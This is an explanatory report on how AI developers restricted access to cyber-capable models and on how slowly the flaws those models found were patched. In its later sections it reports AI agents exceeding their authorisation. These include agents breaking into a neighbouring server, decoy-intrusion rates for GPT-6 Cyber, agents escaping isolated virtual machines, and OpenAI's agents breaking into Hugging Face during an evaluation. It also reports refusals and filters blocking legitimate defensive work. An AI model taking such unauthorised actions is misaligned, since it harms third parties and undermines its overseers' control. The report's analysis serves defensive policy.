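# Restricting access to cyber-capable AI models versus patching critical software first

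## The choice and the ideas behind it

In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. The model could find flaws in software, and write code to exploit them, better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave it to about 50 organisations, most of which build or maintain widely used software, so that they could repair that software before attackers had an equally capable tool. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement that named the programme, describes the work as urgent because comparable capabilities would soon spread, possibly beyond developers committed to deploying them safely.

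The decision combined two measures. Restricted access means limiting a model, or its most dangerous functions, to chosen or verified users. Vendor-first patching means directing model access, money and staff to the makers of critical software so that they fix flaws before the capability is widely available. A developer can do either without the other. Judging these measures requires knowing how people repair software flaws and how slowly they do it.

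### From a flaw to an installed fix

In an invented example, two volunteers maintain a free library that unpacks compressed files, and mail servers, phones and hospital scanners contain copies of it. One line of the library's code uses the length stated in a file without checking it. If the stated length is 200 bytes but the file holds 2,000, the library writes the surplus into memory used for something else. That line is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use to make software do something it should not allow. An exploit is working code or a procedure that uses the flaw, in this case a file whose surplus bytes give the attacker control of the machine.

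Turning a flaw into a working exploit used to be hard in its own right, and this is where Mythos Preview differed most from its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's own tests on a set of flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

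Suppose a security researcher uses an AI model to find the library's flaw. The flaw is now a zero-day, meaning its vendor does not yet know about it. ("Vendor" in this field means whoever can issue the fix, which here is two volunteers.) The researcher first has to triage the finding by checking whether the flaw is real, how severe it is and how soon it needs a fix. The researcher then reports it privately to the volunteers, who triage it again because many such reports are wrong. Daniel Stenberg leads the work on curl, a data-transfer tool that runs in cars and medical devices. His team received 185 reports in 2025, and fewer than 5% of them described real security problems, according to KIOS's *How AI is getting better at finding security holes*.

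Once convinced, the volunteers write a patch, test that it does not break mail servers that rely on the old behaviour, and release a new version. The release usually comes with an advisory, a public notice describing the flaw and the versions it affects. The flaw also gets a number in the CVE list, the international register of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes in detail how the list works.

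The hospital is still exposed until the scanner's manufacturer adds the new library to its own software and issues an update, and someone at the hospital installs it. Until then the flaw is an n-day, meaning one that has been disclosed or fixed but is still present on unpatched systems. The patch gap is the time between outsiders being able to read a fix and users' machines running the fixed version. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, cites a measurement showing that large organisations can need over half a year to update client software on 90% of their machines.

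An attacker has less to do. He finds the same flaw, builds an exploit and sends the file, without having to keep old mail servers running or persuade a hospital to update. The volunteers' patch also gives him a second way to find the flaw, because he can compare the old and new versions of the library, see which line changed and work out what it fixed. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, a game-theoretic study of how to release AI models, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) start from this difference in the number of steps. They argue that the attacker finishes first unless something offsets the defender's disadvantage.

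### Telling the vendor first

The usual remedy is coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the vulnerability privately to its vendor and publishes it only after a fix or a deadline, often 90 days. Without a deadline, a vendor can put off the repair indefinitely. If the patch arrives early, the finder by convention waits about another 45 days before publishing details, so that users have time to update. The practice has developed over three decades. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, cites research in which disclosure by outsiders greatly sped up companies' patches. China has made part of the practice law. Since September 2021, Mosk notes, vendors there must report vulnerabilities in their products to a ministry within two days, and researchers may not publish details before a fix exists.

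The 90-day deadline is already shrinking. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a deadline of 30 days if they are critical or high-severity and 45 days otherwise. The target is seven days for flaws that attackers are already using. A shorter deadline makes sense if someone else is likely to find the flaw soon, but it is hard on volunteers. In the same policy, Anthropic promises to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it large numbers of reports.

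Landolt and colleagues name three conditions under which telling the vendor first works. Attackers must not already know the flaw, the vendor must patch it before somebody else finds it, and users must install the published patch before attackers can turn it into an exploit.

Nobody could be sure that attackers didn't already know about a flaw. One older study that Lbath and colleagues cite found that zero-day attacks had gone on for 312 days on average before disclosure. When attackers have known about a flaw for most of a year, the victims still need the patch, but keeping the flaw secret for 90 days mainly prevents them from learning that they are at risk.

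Independent rediscovery used to be rare. The same survey estimates that others find about 5.7% of privately held zero-days in a year. At that rate, the chance that a second party finds the library's flaw during a 90-day silence is about 1.4%, a risk worth taking for a tested patch. But that estimate dates from when searching took skilled people weeks. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times over OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost under $20,000 in total and turned up a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. Anyone with the same model and budget could attempt the same search, and two parties running one model over the same code are hardly independent searchers. If the yearly rediscovery rate rose to 50% (an illustrative figure), the chance over 90 days would be about 16%. Keeping that chance low is a major purpose of restricted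 access.

The race between exploiting a flaw and installing its patch looks even worse for defenders. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, point out that attackers can use a patch to find the bug it fixes. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview can get from patch to exploit in hours, which used to take weeks. Even then, machines that waited six months for an update were exposed. Disclosure probably still worked because attackers left most flaws alone. Of the roughly 177,000 vulnerabilities in Mosk's data, published since January 2024, about 1% show known exploitation within two or three months. Exploits that are easier to produce could raise that share. But when Lbath and colleagues compared a decade of public records, the time from disclosure to attack had not noticeably changed.

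### Four ways to release a model

Coordinated disclosure deals with one flaw at a time. Landolt and colleagues observe that when a model can find thousands, the decision shifts to the company that trained it, which now chooses who can use it to find them. The parallel is imperfect because a vendor can end the danger of a single flaw by patching it, but nobody can remove a capability that other companies are about to build as well.

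A developer can release the model to the public. Attackers and defenders then get it on the same day, and every maintainer can use it to search their own code, including maintainers unknown to any selection committee. In practice, developers still restrict some uses. The public versions of Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 limit high-risk cyber work, Mosk notes, while vetted security professionals can get less restricted versions. These limits also block legitimate users, and developers keep adjusting them. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*), and Anthropic maintains that its safeguards are as strong as before.

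Another policy indefinitely restricts the model, or its strongest cyber functions, to vetted users. Anthropic's verification programme of October 2026, for example, covers current and future models, and security teams apply for one of three tiers of access. Such restrictions protect only as long as outsiders lack a substitute, meaning another model or route that gives them a comparable capability.

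A defender-first window gives selected defenders access to a model for a limited period before wider release. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) set out such a sequence for Mythos-class models, with access for more partners first and general release once the company had much stronger safeguards. The argument for a temporary restriction rests on the forecast by Carlini and colleagues that AI will favour defenders in the long run but perhaps attackers in the short run. They cite the fuzzer, a program that feeds random input to other software until it crashes, as a precedent. Fuzzers helped attackers, as they concede, but then became a standard defensive tool. This precedent is good evidence for the long-run forecast but weaker support for a defender-first window, since anyone can download AFL, the fuzzer they name, for free.

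Finally, a developer can withhold the model from everyone. That does not stop a competitor from building one, and the flaws remain unless the developer searches for them itself. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview by May. So even complete withholding allows some vendor-first patching.

### Where restriction and patching help each other, and where they compete

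Restricting access to a model gives defenders time to patch software before attackers obtain a comparable one. In the library example, suppose that attackers obtain such a model 180 days after the chosen defenders do. The volunteers receive the report on day 20 and ship the fix on day 50, and by day 180 two thirds of the machines run it. The defenders' head start, meaning the protection they have deployed before attackers obtain a comparable capability, covers only those machines. If no one had told the volunteers about the flaw, the 180 days would have protected no one. If the model had gone public on day 0, the volunteers might still have shipped the fix on day 50, but attackers would have had seven weeks to find the flaw with the same model, and after that could have read the patch to find it.

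Real vendors have been slower to patch than the volunteers in the hypothetical example. As of 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to open-source projects and knew that 629 of them, about one in eight, had been patched.

The two measures draw on the same people, though. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models repair as a queue. If flaws arrive faster than an organisation can validate, patch, test and deploy, finding more of them does not necessarily make anyone safer. A short period of exclusive access fills that queue quickly, because those with access have a strong incentive to report flaws before it ends. By May several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Stenberg told NPR that working out whether there is a problem and agreeing on what it is usually takes longer than writing the fix.

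Restricting access and patching also compete for money. In April Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Credits can pay for a model to draft patches but not for volunteers to review them.

Deciding how many organisations should get access is more awkward, because each one that joins can repair more software but also adds people who could leak the model's findings or misuse the model. Stenberg, who was outside Project Glasswing, complained that it had left out projects that are "actually cornerstones of the Internet". Anthropic has since widened access, and its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes the effort for a later model. Defenders also disagree about the release date, because a vendor in the middle of a long repair wants it late and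 a maintainer without access wants it early.

Defenders can also patch software without waiting for access to a restricted model. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a code-scanning tool for business customers, those customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, mostly in their own code.

### Two questions in dispute

Whether controlled release postpones harm to defenders depends on how well attackers would have done if everyone had received the model at once. Postponement has some value by itself, but an attack that comes six months later still harms a hospital that hasn't patched its software. The delay prevents harm only where somebody installs the fix before attackers gain similar capabilities.

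Mosk has the most direct evidence. Compared with Chinese technology firms that could not get access to Mythos Preview, firms with early access more than doubled the vulnerabilities they disclosed, and the share that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds. The number of exploited vulnerabilities did not change. A share can fall because the total has grown, so the result rules out a wave of attacks on the newly published flaws more clearly than it shows that attackers lost anything. Mosk observes the fixes that vendors publish, but not whether users install them.

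The delay harms defenders who don't have access to the restricted model. Data Protection Report's *When AI becomes the cyber attacker* (2026) predicts that controlled release will concentrate the advantage among organisations already at the frontier of security, and questions how much of it will reach those that need it most. But excluded defenders can still use the public models, so they lose only what the restricted model would add. Stenberg's team found and fixed more vulnerabilities in the first three months of 2026 than in either of the two previous years, all before Project Glasswing began.

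That loss has to be weighed against the fact that attackers also go without the restricted model. Whether the exchange is good for a particular defender depends on whether the defender or the attackers would have used the model faster. Attackers would probably have been faster than two volunteers with a full inbox. A software company with its own security team and control over its own updates might have been better off under public release, and the delay hurts that company even if it spares the volunteers an attack.

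## How access to cyber-capable models is restricted

A developer can decide who may use a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and for what, so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. This strategy has been called differential access since 2025. Its proponents complain that developers usually decide on access by asking how criminals could misuse a capability, and seldom ask which important defenders could use it safely.

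The proponents describe three approaches, with no sharp boundaries between them. Under Promote Access, meant for lower-risk capabilities, a developer opens the model to everyone or gives defenders incentives to adopt it. Manage Access is for more dangerous capabilities. The developer monitors vetted defenders and gives them more access than the public, often in tiers. Deny by Default is for capabilities that could, for example, give a small criminal gang the powers of a state. Either a select few defenders use the model under tight control, or its owner uses it to test their networks and gives them the results.

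The proponents concede that each approach has drawbacks. Open access leaves the developer with little oversight of misuse. Tiered access takes administrative work, which can slow down legitimate defenders, and badly designed tiers widen the gap between rich and poor organisations. Strict denial risks what the proponents call an "offensive overhang", in which an adversary steals or builds the capability and attacks defenders who have never worked with it. Under any approach, many water utilities, schools and hospitals lack the staff to use an advanced security tool, even if offered one, so the proponents would rather give access to the software suppliers and security firms these organisations depend on.

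### Deciding that a model needs restriction

The danger a model poses is hard to measure directly, since it depends on how easily attackers could adopt the model and how well their targets defend themselves. The proponents of differential access therefore use capability as a stand-in. They borrow a seven-level scale from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The scale runs from no cyber skill to the skill of a well-resourced state. A model is classified by its highest level in any area, so one with an apprentice's skill at one task and a state's skill at another is restricted as a state-level system.

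OpenAI's policy for rating dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, includes thresholds called High and Critical. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that two of its models are rated High but not Critical. Anyone can use GPT-5.6 Sol, which has filters on its cyber functions, but only vetted customers can use GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol with extra training for security work.

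Capability explains only part of that difference. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better at turning known flaws into working exploits, but Sol, with its filters off, did better on a harder exploit-writing test at the standard run length and on a test of finding vulnerabilities and reporting them well. OpenAI's own post contradicts the claim in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* that the cyber model was ahead on every task. GPT-5.6-Cyber seldom refuses requests, and that is largely what OpenAI is restricting access to.

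OpenAI can still release a model it rates Critical. In November 2026 it introduced GPT-6 Cyber, which has that rating, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). OpenAI gave it first to a small number of approved customers. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, attributes this limit to fears that the model could make cyberattacks much more powerful in the wrong hands.

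Anthropic gave a somewhat different reason for withholding Mythos Preview from the public, saying that it first had to develop safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. By that reasoning, better safeguards could justify releasing an equally capable model.

### Choosing or verifying users

Anthropic chose which organisations got access through Project Glasswing, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation. Tolomia's *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (2026) reports that in June the company invited about 150 more, each of which had to meet its security criteria. Choosing recipients this way suits vendor-first patching, since one repair by Apple or the Linux Foundation can protect everyone who runs their software. It also lets the developer decide who gets access, and by June organisations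 had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for it, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

OpenAI relied more on applications for access. Through its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme, it vetted security researchers and organisations and gave them fuller use of its models. In June, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) recommended the general model GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for most defenders. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model, was for verified defenders whose authorised work required it, and came with stronger verification and monitoring. In August, the company reorganised access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defensive work and Daybreak Red for advanced research and testing. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* specifies that the Red tier requires separate approval.

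Anthropic has since moved towards the same arrangement. When it launched Project Glasswing, it promised a Cyber Verification Program for professionals whose legitimate work its safeguards would block. The programme first offered a single level of access to its Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic split it into three tiers and added the more capable Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms. In the table, "red teaming" means attacking an organisation's systems with its permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do.

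| Tier | Who can apply | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised red teaming, exploit development |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Authorised red teaming of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
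| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Finding vulnerabilities, incident response, testing patches |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations | Advanced vulnerability research, testing exploits, red teaming |

Anthropic's checks get stricter with each tier of access. A volunteer who works on a compression library could apply for Defense Access with a passport, possibly a live selfie, and a description of their work, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. A security-testing firm applying for Red Team Access needs evidence that is harder to fake, such as a recent credit for discovering a registered vulnerability. It must also attest to background checks on its staff and to controls on its devices and networks. Anthropic aims to review these applications within two weeks, but high demand has made reviews take longer. Anthropic reviews every application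 for Specialized Access together with the US government.

Existing Glasswing members move straight into Specialized Access. New applicants must show that they have authority to test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems or interbank transfers, and must list what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Running critical infrastructure isn't enough on its own. Some Glasswing members would probably not qualify if they applied today, so Anthropic's choices in April and June still affect who has the fullest access.

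Approval for one model can also extend to later ones. Anthropic's tiers cover new models as they appear. OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Cyber and gave it to selected Red customers first. A second selection delays access for the other customers, but it lets the company reconsider any customer it vetted for a weaker model.

### What approved users may do

Approval covers particular kinds of work. In all three tiers, Anthropic prohibits the mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service until it fails), physical damage, extortion and election interference, along with any request that states a malicious purpose. Cycode, a security company in the programme, says Anthropic blocks ransomware writing for everybody because it has almost no defensive use. Exploiting a vulnerability can be part of an attack or a way to check that a reported flaw is real, so, according to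 Cycode, Anthropic can lift the block on it for verified users.

Approval also depends on the user's relationship to the software being tested. By default, Anthropic approves members to work on their own code and systems, and to look independently for flaws in other people's software under the programme's rules. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate approval for each service. Its own staff must operate the model and review the results, and the client may not prompt the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model.

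OpenAI has a similar rule. Its partners, which include Accenture, IBM and Cloudflare, may use Blue or Red in their work for customers, but only the partner has access to the model (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, OpenAI, 2026). A hospital with no security team can then receive a checked finding, and perhaps help installing the fix, without qualifying for an account. Proponents of differential access recommended something close to this for such organisations, although the hospital still needs a provider and a way to pay for one.

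### Refusals and classifiers

Developers enforce these limits mainly by training the model to decline certain requests and by adding classifiers, separate programs that screen its inputs or outputs and block what looks dangerous. Either method can obstruct honest work. In August, many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

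Daybreak Blue removes OpenAI's system-level filters from GPT-5.6 Sol but does not change the model's training. Daybreak Red gives users a model that OpenAI has trained to refuse less. To measure the difference, OpenAI built an internal test of how often its models comply with advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits, bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
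|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Cyber (Daybreak Red) | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber (its predecessor) | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Daybreak Blue) | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (standard) | 1.5% |

For requests of this kind, removing the filters made almost no difference because Sol still refused. Blue may still help with the tasks OpenAI meant it for, such as malware analysis and incident response, which the filters can block by mistake and which this test leaves out. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that Blue closes the gap that had left responders at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, unable to use frontier models during an attack.

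OpenAI wrote the requests for this internal test, ran it, and trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less. Its announcement includes a few sample prompts but not the full set or the number of requests. If there were 200, the difference between 1.5% and 2.0% would be a single request. The gap between 2% and 95% is far too wide to be due to chance, and it is good evidence that the company changed the model's behaviour as it intended. However, a model can complete a request without producing a working exploit, and a refusal of a plainly worded request shows little about how a model would respond to a disguised one.

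OpenAI's internal scores are also hard to compare over time. In June, OpenAI reported a score of 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models turn known flaws into working exploits. In November, it reported 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it says is better at this task. OpenAI had switched to a new implementation of the benchmark in between, which probably explains the drop.

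If GPT-5.6-Cyber complies with 95% of requests like those in the completion test, its refusals will stop few people who shouldn't be using it. The safety of Daybreak Red therefore depends heavily on customer checks, account security and monitoring. In its scheme, Anthropic relies more on filters, which it adjusts for each tier, and warns members that these will still block some permitted work.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

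Anthropic normally requires members of its verification programme to let it retain their data, so that it can detect misuse and have people review what its automated systems flag. This is a demanding condition for security teams, whose prompts may describe unpatched holes in their own networks. Organisations already exempt from data retention for the most capable models may keep that exemption for internal work, and Anthropic is developing an option for eligible customers to store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. For now, the company has to decide customer by customer whether to give up its view of how the models are used in order to reach defenders who cannot share their data.

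Developers of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, have to monitor the model as well as the user. An honest tester may ask an agent to examine one server and find that it has broken into a neighbouring one. OpenAI therefore urges customers of its coding agent, Codex, to use a mode that reviews risky actions before the agent takes them. For GPT-6 Cyber, it strengthened monitoring for actions that exceed the user's authorisation. Help Net Security reports a test with a decoy service that the agent could have attacked but had no permission to touch. GPT-6 Cyber left the decoy alone in 99.93% of runs without safety instructions and in all runs with them. At the lower rate, 10,000 unsupervised runs would produce about seven intrusions.

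When monitoring turns up a violation, the developer can withdraw access. Anthropic can review, narrow or end a member's access at its sole discretion, and it counts serving customers without approval as grounds for removal. In Anthropic's developer console, a company that exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users automatically loses programme access in every workspace until it is back under the limit.

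Withdrawing a member's access blocks his future requests but doesn't delete the output he has already saved. If that output includes a working exploit for a compression library, mail servers and hospital scanners that run the old version remain vulnerable until they are patched.

### Widening the release

In April, Anthropic said it eventually wanted users to be able to deploy models of Mythos Preview's class safely at scale. It planned to test its new safeguards on an Opus model first, since mistakes with a less dangerous model would do less harm. CyberScoop reports that in early June the company was still declining to release Mythos-class models to the public because it lacked sufficient safeguards.

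About a week later, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards. It also launched Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions, but kept access limited. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work might be routed away from Fable 5 as a result. It is sensible to start with filters that block too much and loosen them later, because an attack cannot be undone. Pogorelec's report on Fable 5.2 showed that by November Anthropic was blocking far fewer requests.

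Anthropic also loosened its limits on Mythos models. In April, only about 50 chosen organisations could use one. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic had no timetable for a formal programme to decide who could use Mythos 5. Four months later, individual researchers and open-source maintainers with an ordinary paid subscription could apply for Mythos 5.1 through Defense Access. Defense Access keeps some safeguards, so its members got less access than Glasswing members did, but this was still a very large expansion in half a year.

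Anthropic made wider release conditional on its own safeguards rather than on how many vulnerabilities vendors had fixed or how many users had installed the fixes. One argument for this is that a public model with working filters gives attackers little help, even if much software remains unpatched. A developer can also test its filters, but it can't make hospitals update their software. If the filters fail, however, attackers can use the model regardless of how far patching has progressed. A period of early access for defenders that ends when the safeguards are ready may therefore end too early for those who are slowest to patch.

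Chosen defenders got Mythos Preview first, but OpenAI released its next generation in a different order. Axios reports that in August OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra, its new general model, which had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. Days later it gave approved defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, from the older generation. In September OpenAI began releasing Astra to the public in a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, and kept the full cyber functions for a small group of testers. GPT-6 Cyber, the version of Astra trained for security work, followed on 5 November, with access for all Red customers planned for later. Apart from the testers, vetted defenders therefore waited at least a month longer for the specialised model than the public did for the general one.

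### How restriction fails

A developer can approve the wrong person, because an identity check reveals little about an applicant's intentions and a skilled criminal may hold the same certificates as an honest tester. Anthropic asks for evidence it can confirm independently, such as an entry in a public register, and usually rejects screenshots. This makes it harder to pose as a security firm, but an employee of a real firm could still abuse their access.

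Attackers can also take over an approved user's account. Since 1 September, OpenAI has required every individual Daybreak account to use a hardware security key, a small physical device needed to log in. From 15 December, Anthropic will require login methods that resist phishing, even for Defense Access. It will also stop accepting long-lived API keys, the strings of text that let a program use an account and work for anyone who copies them. Until then, members must replace these keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key may work for up to a week.

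Recipients may also leak, either by passing on access or by revealing the unpatched flaws and exploits that the model has found for them. This risk grows with the number of recipients. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation has an independent 0.5% chance of a serious leak in a year. The chance of at least one leak is then 1 − 0.995ⁿ for n organisations, or about 22% for 50 and 63% for 200. Proponents of differential access add that privileged access makes organisations more attractive targets, so the chance for each might rise too. However, a leak from one vendor about its own product does less harm than the loss of an account that can search any code.

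Theft of a model's weights, the learned parameters that make it work, would be worse than theft of an account. A developer can close a stolen account but can't recall a copied model, which the thief can run without classifiers or monitoring. Project Glasswing's partners use Mythos Preview through Anthropic or large cloud providers and don't each need a copy, so the weights need protecting mainly at those companies. Such companies' defences aren't perfect. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to help secure its own systems, including its model-training infrastructure. In controlled tests, according to Help Net Security, agents using it and other OpenAI models combined several vulnerabilities to escape from isolated virtual machines and run code on the host computers. OpenAI then patched software and tightened its network restrictions.

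In the best-known failure of 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face in July during an evaluation of their cyber skills. OpenAI has said that GPT-5.6-Cyber was not among the models involved. Vetting customers could not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI was running the agents itself.

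## How findings become patches

Restricted access gives vendors time to repair their software, but many people have to work on a possible flaw flagged by a model before there is a fix that anyone can install. Anthropic has published the fullest record of this work. The company gives Mythos Preview to partners and also uses it, along with other Claude models, to scan open-source projects itself. It keeps a public count of what happens to the findings.

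### From a suspicion to a published fix

A scan produces candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as all the distinct crashes and suspected vulnerabilities that Claude reports, before anyone checks them. In the compression library, a candidate might be a note that one line uses the length stated in a file without checking it, along with a file that crashes the program. Scanning takes computing power and hardly any human work, so a company can do more of it by spending more money.

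Then a person has to reproduce the problem. Anthropic mostly relies on six outside security firms for this. Their staff run the file, decide whether the crash is a real flaw and reassess its severity, because the model's rating may not account for, for example, the mail server already rejecting such files. Few people have the skill to do this. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that, as of early October, people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates.

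A working exploit makes a report much quicker to check. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which maintains a widely used encryption library, calls such a report "basically job done for an engineer" in Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs a large network that delivers and protects websites, noticed the same thing when it used Mythos Preview, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview found over 10,000 serious security flaws*.

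Once reviewers have confirmed a flaw, they check for an existing fix and for duplicate reports, since somebody else may have reported the bug or the model may have described it in several ways. Reviewers can have many duplicates to find. Anthropic's total of reported flaws fell from October to November because the company discovered that many of its own reports duplicated one another.

The reviewers then report the flaw to the maintainers. Anthropic labels the report as AI-generated and includes a possible patch if its tools have produced one. The maintainers assess the flaw again, and Anthropic generally defers to them on how severe it is. They also have to write or correct the patch and test it, which only people who know the code well can do safely. A suggested patch doesn't always save them much work. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes a few that were almost exactly right,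 but more often someone had to work through an overlong report and write the fix.

After releasing the new version, the maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory. Before Anthropic publishes a finding's details, it publishes a hash of them, which is a code computed from the text. Once the details are public, outsiders can use the hash to check that nobody has altered them.

### The figures of 22 May

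Six weeks after announcing Project Glasswing, Anthropic reported how far its own open-source findings had got.

| What Anthropic counted | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates of any severity | 23,019 |
| Candidates the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of those 6,202, assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Of those 1,752, valid | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Of those 1,752, confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) |
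| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Of those 530, patched | 75 |
| Of those 75, with a public advisory | 65 |

The 530 reported flaws include some that are not among the 1,094 confirmed ones. Some maintainers had asked for raw findings, so Anthropic sent out 1,129 bugs without fully assessing them. The 530 include 175 of these bugs, which the model rated high or critical. People had assessed the other 355 or so. Another 827 confirmed flaws of the same severity were waiting for Anthropic to report them. The 355 and the 827 add up to more than 1,094, perhaps because reviewers had raised the rating of some flaws that the model had rated minor.

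The sensible measure of patching is 75 out of 530, or 14%. Dividing 75 by all 6,202 candidates gives about 1%, but maintainers had never heard of most of them.

Anthropic projected that its existing candidates would yield nearly 3,900 real high- or critical-severity flaws, which is 62.4% of 6,202. The projection assumes that the 1,752 assessed candidates resemble the rest. If reviewers started with the most convincing ones, the eventual number will be lower. The 90.6% figure includes duplicates and bugs that a maintainer may decline to fix, so it is good evidence that the model seldom reports nonexistent bugs but weaker evidence of how many patches are needed.

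Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still well within the 90-day deadline. Some maintainers fix flaws without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic has to search for the patches with Claude and probably misses some. The people receiving the reports also already had more work than they could handle. Anthropic said a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but in May that average could include only flaws already patched, which were probably the easier ones.

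### What had changed by November

The latest count, from 2 November, covers flaws of every severity, so the fair comparison is with Anthropic's May figures for all severities, published on the same dashboard.

| All severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
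| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the backlog grew. Over those 164 days, reported flaws rose by about 21 a day and patches by about three. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the 4,458 reports without a known patch, even if no new ones arrived. Many of these reports won't need a patch, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 total directly to maintainers and warns that those may include false positives.

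The 90-day deadline no longer explains much of the shortfall in patches, because by 20 August it had passed for all 1,596 reports made up to 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, about three fifths would still have had no known patch. The real shortfall is smaller because the reports included duplicates and probably some false alarms, but maintainers had clearly not caught up even with more time.

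Critics have used an even lower figure. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, only 15 more than in September, and calls the result "a staggering failure". Press coverage repeated the number, including Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The figure is almost certainly too low, although VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has followed the project closely. Anthropic's dashboard gives 629 patches for the same date. The gap may arise because the ledger withholds most details of a flaw until its disclosure period ends. VulnCheck itself has traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic, and vendors usually publish such an entry together with a fix. VulnCheck also compares the 217 with all 37,966 candidates, although maintainers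 had received only 5,087 of them.

VulnCheck's more serious worry is that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's findings wait, but the ledger is much weaker evidence of this than VulnCheck suggests. VulnCheck points to the number of duplicates in the ledger, which rose from two in September to 1,670 in November. Anthropic, however, defines a duplicate as an entry that matches another of its own findings. It withdraws entries that match an issue already known to others, and withdrawals rose much less, from 245 to 419, some of them for clerical reasons.

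Even confirmed flaws are still waiting to be reported. By November the security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reports by this route. Some of the other 4,147 are duplicates or bugs that have already been fixed. Anthropic says it has not yet reported many others because it lacks the capacity. Holding them back may spare an overworked project, but a vendor can't repair a flaw it doesn't know about, and each week of delay shortens the head start that restricted access gives defenders.

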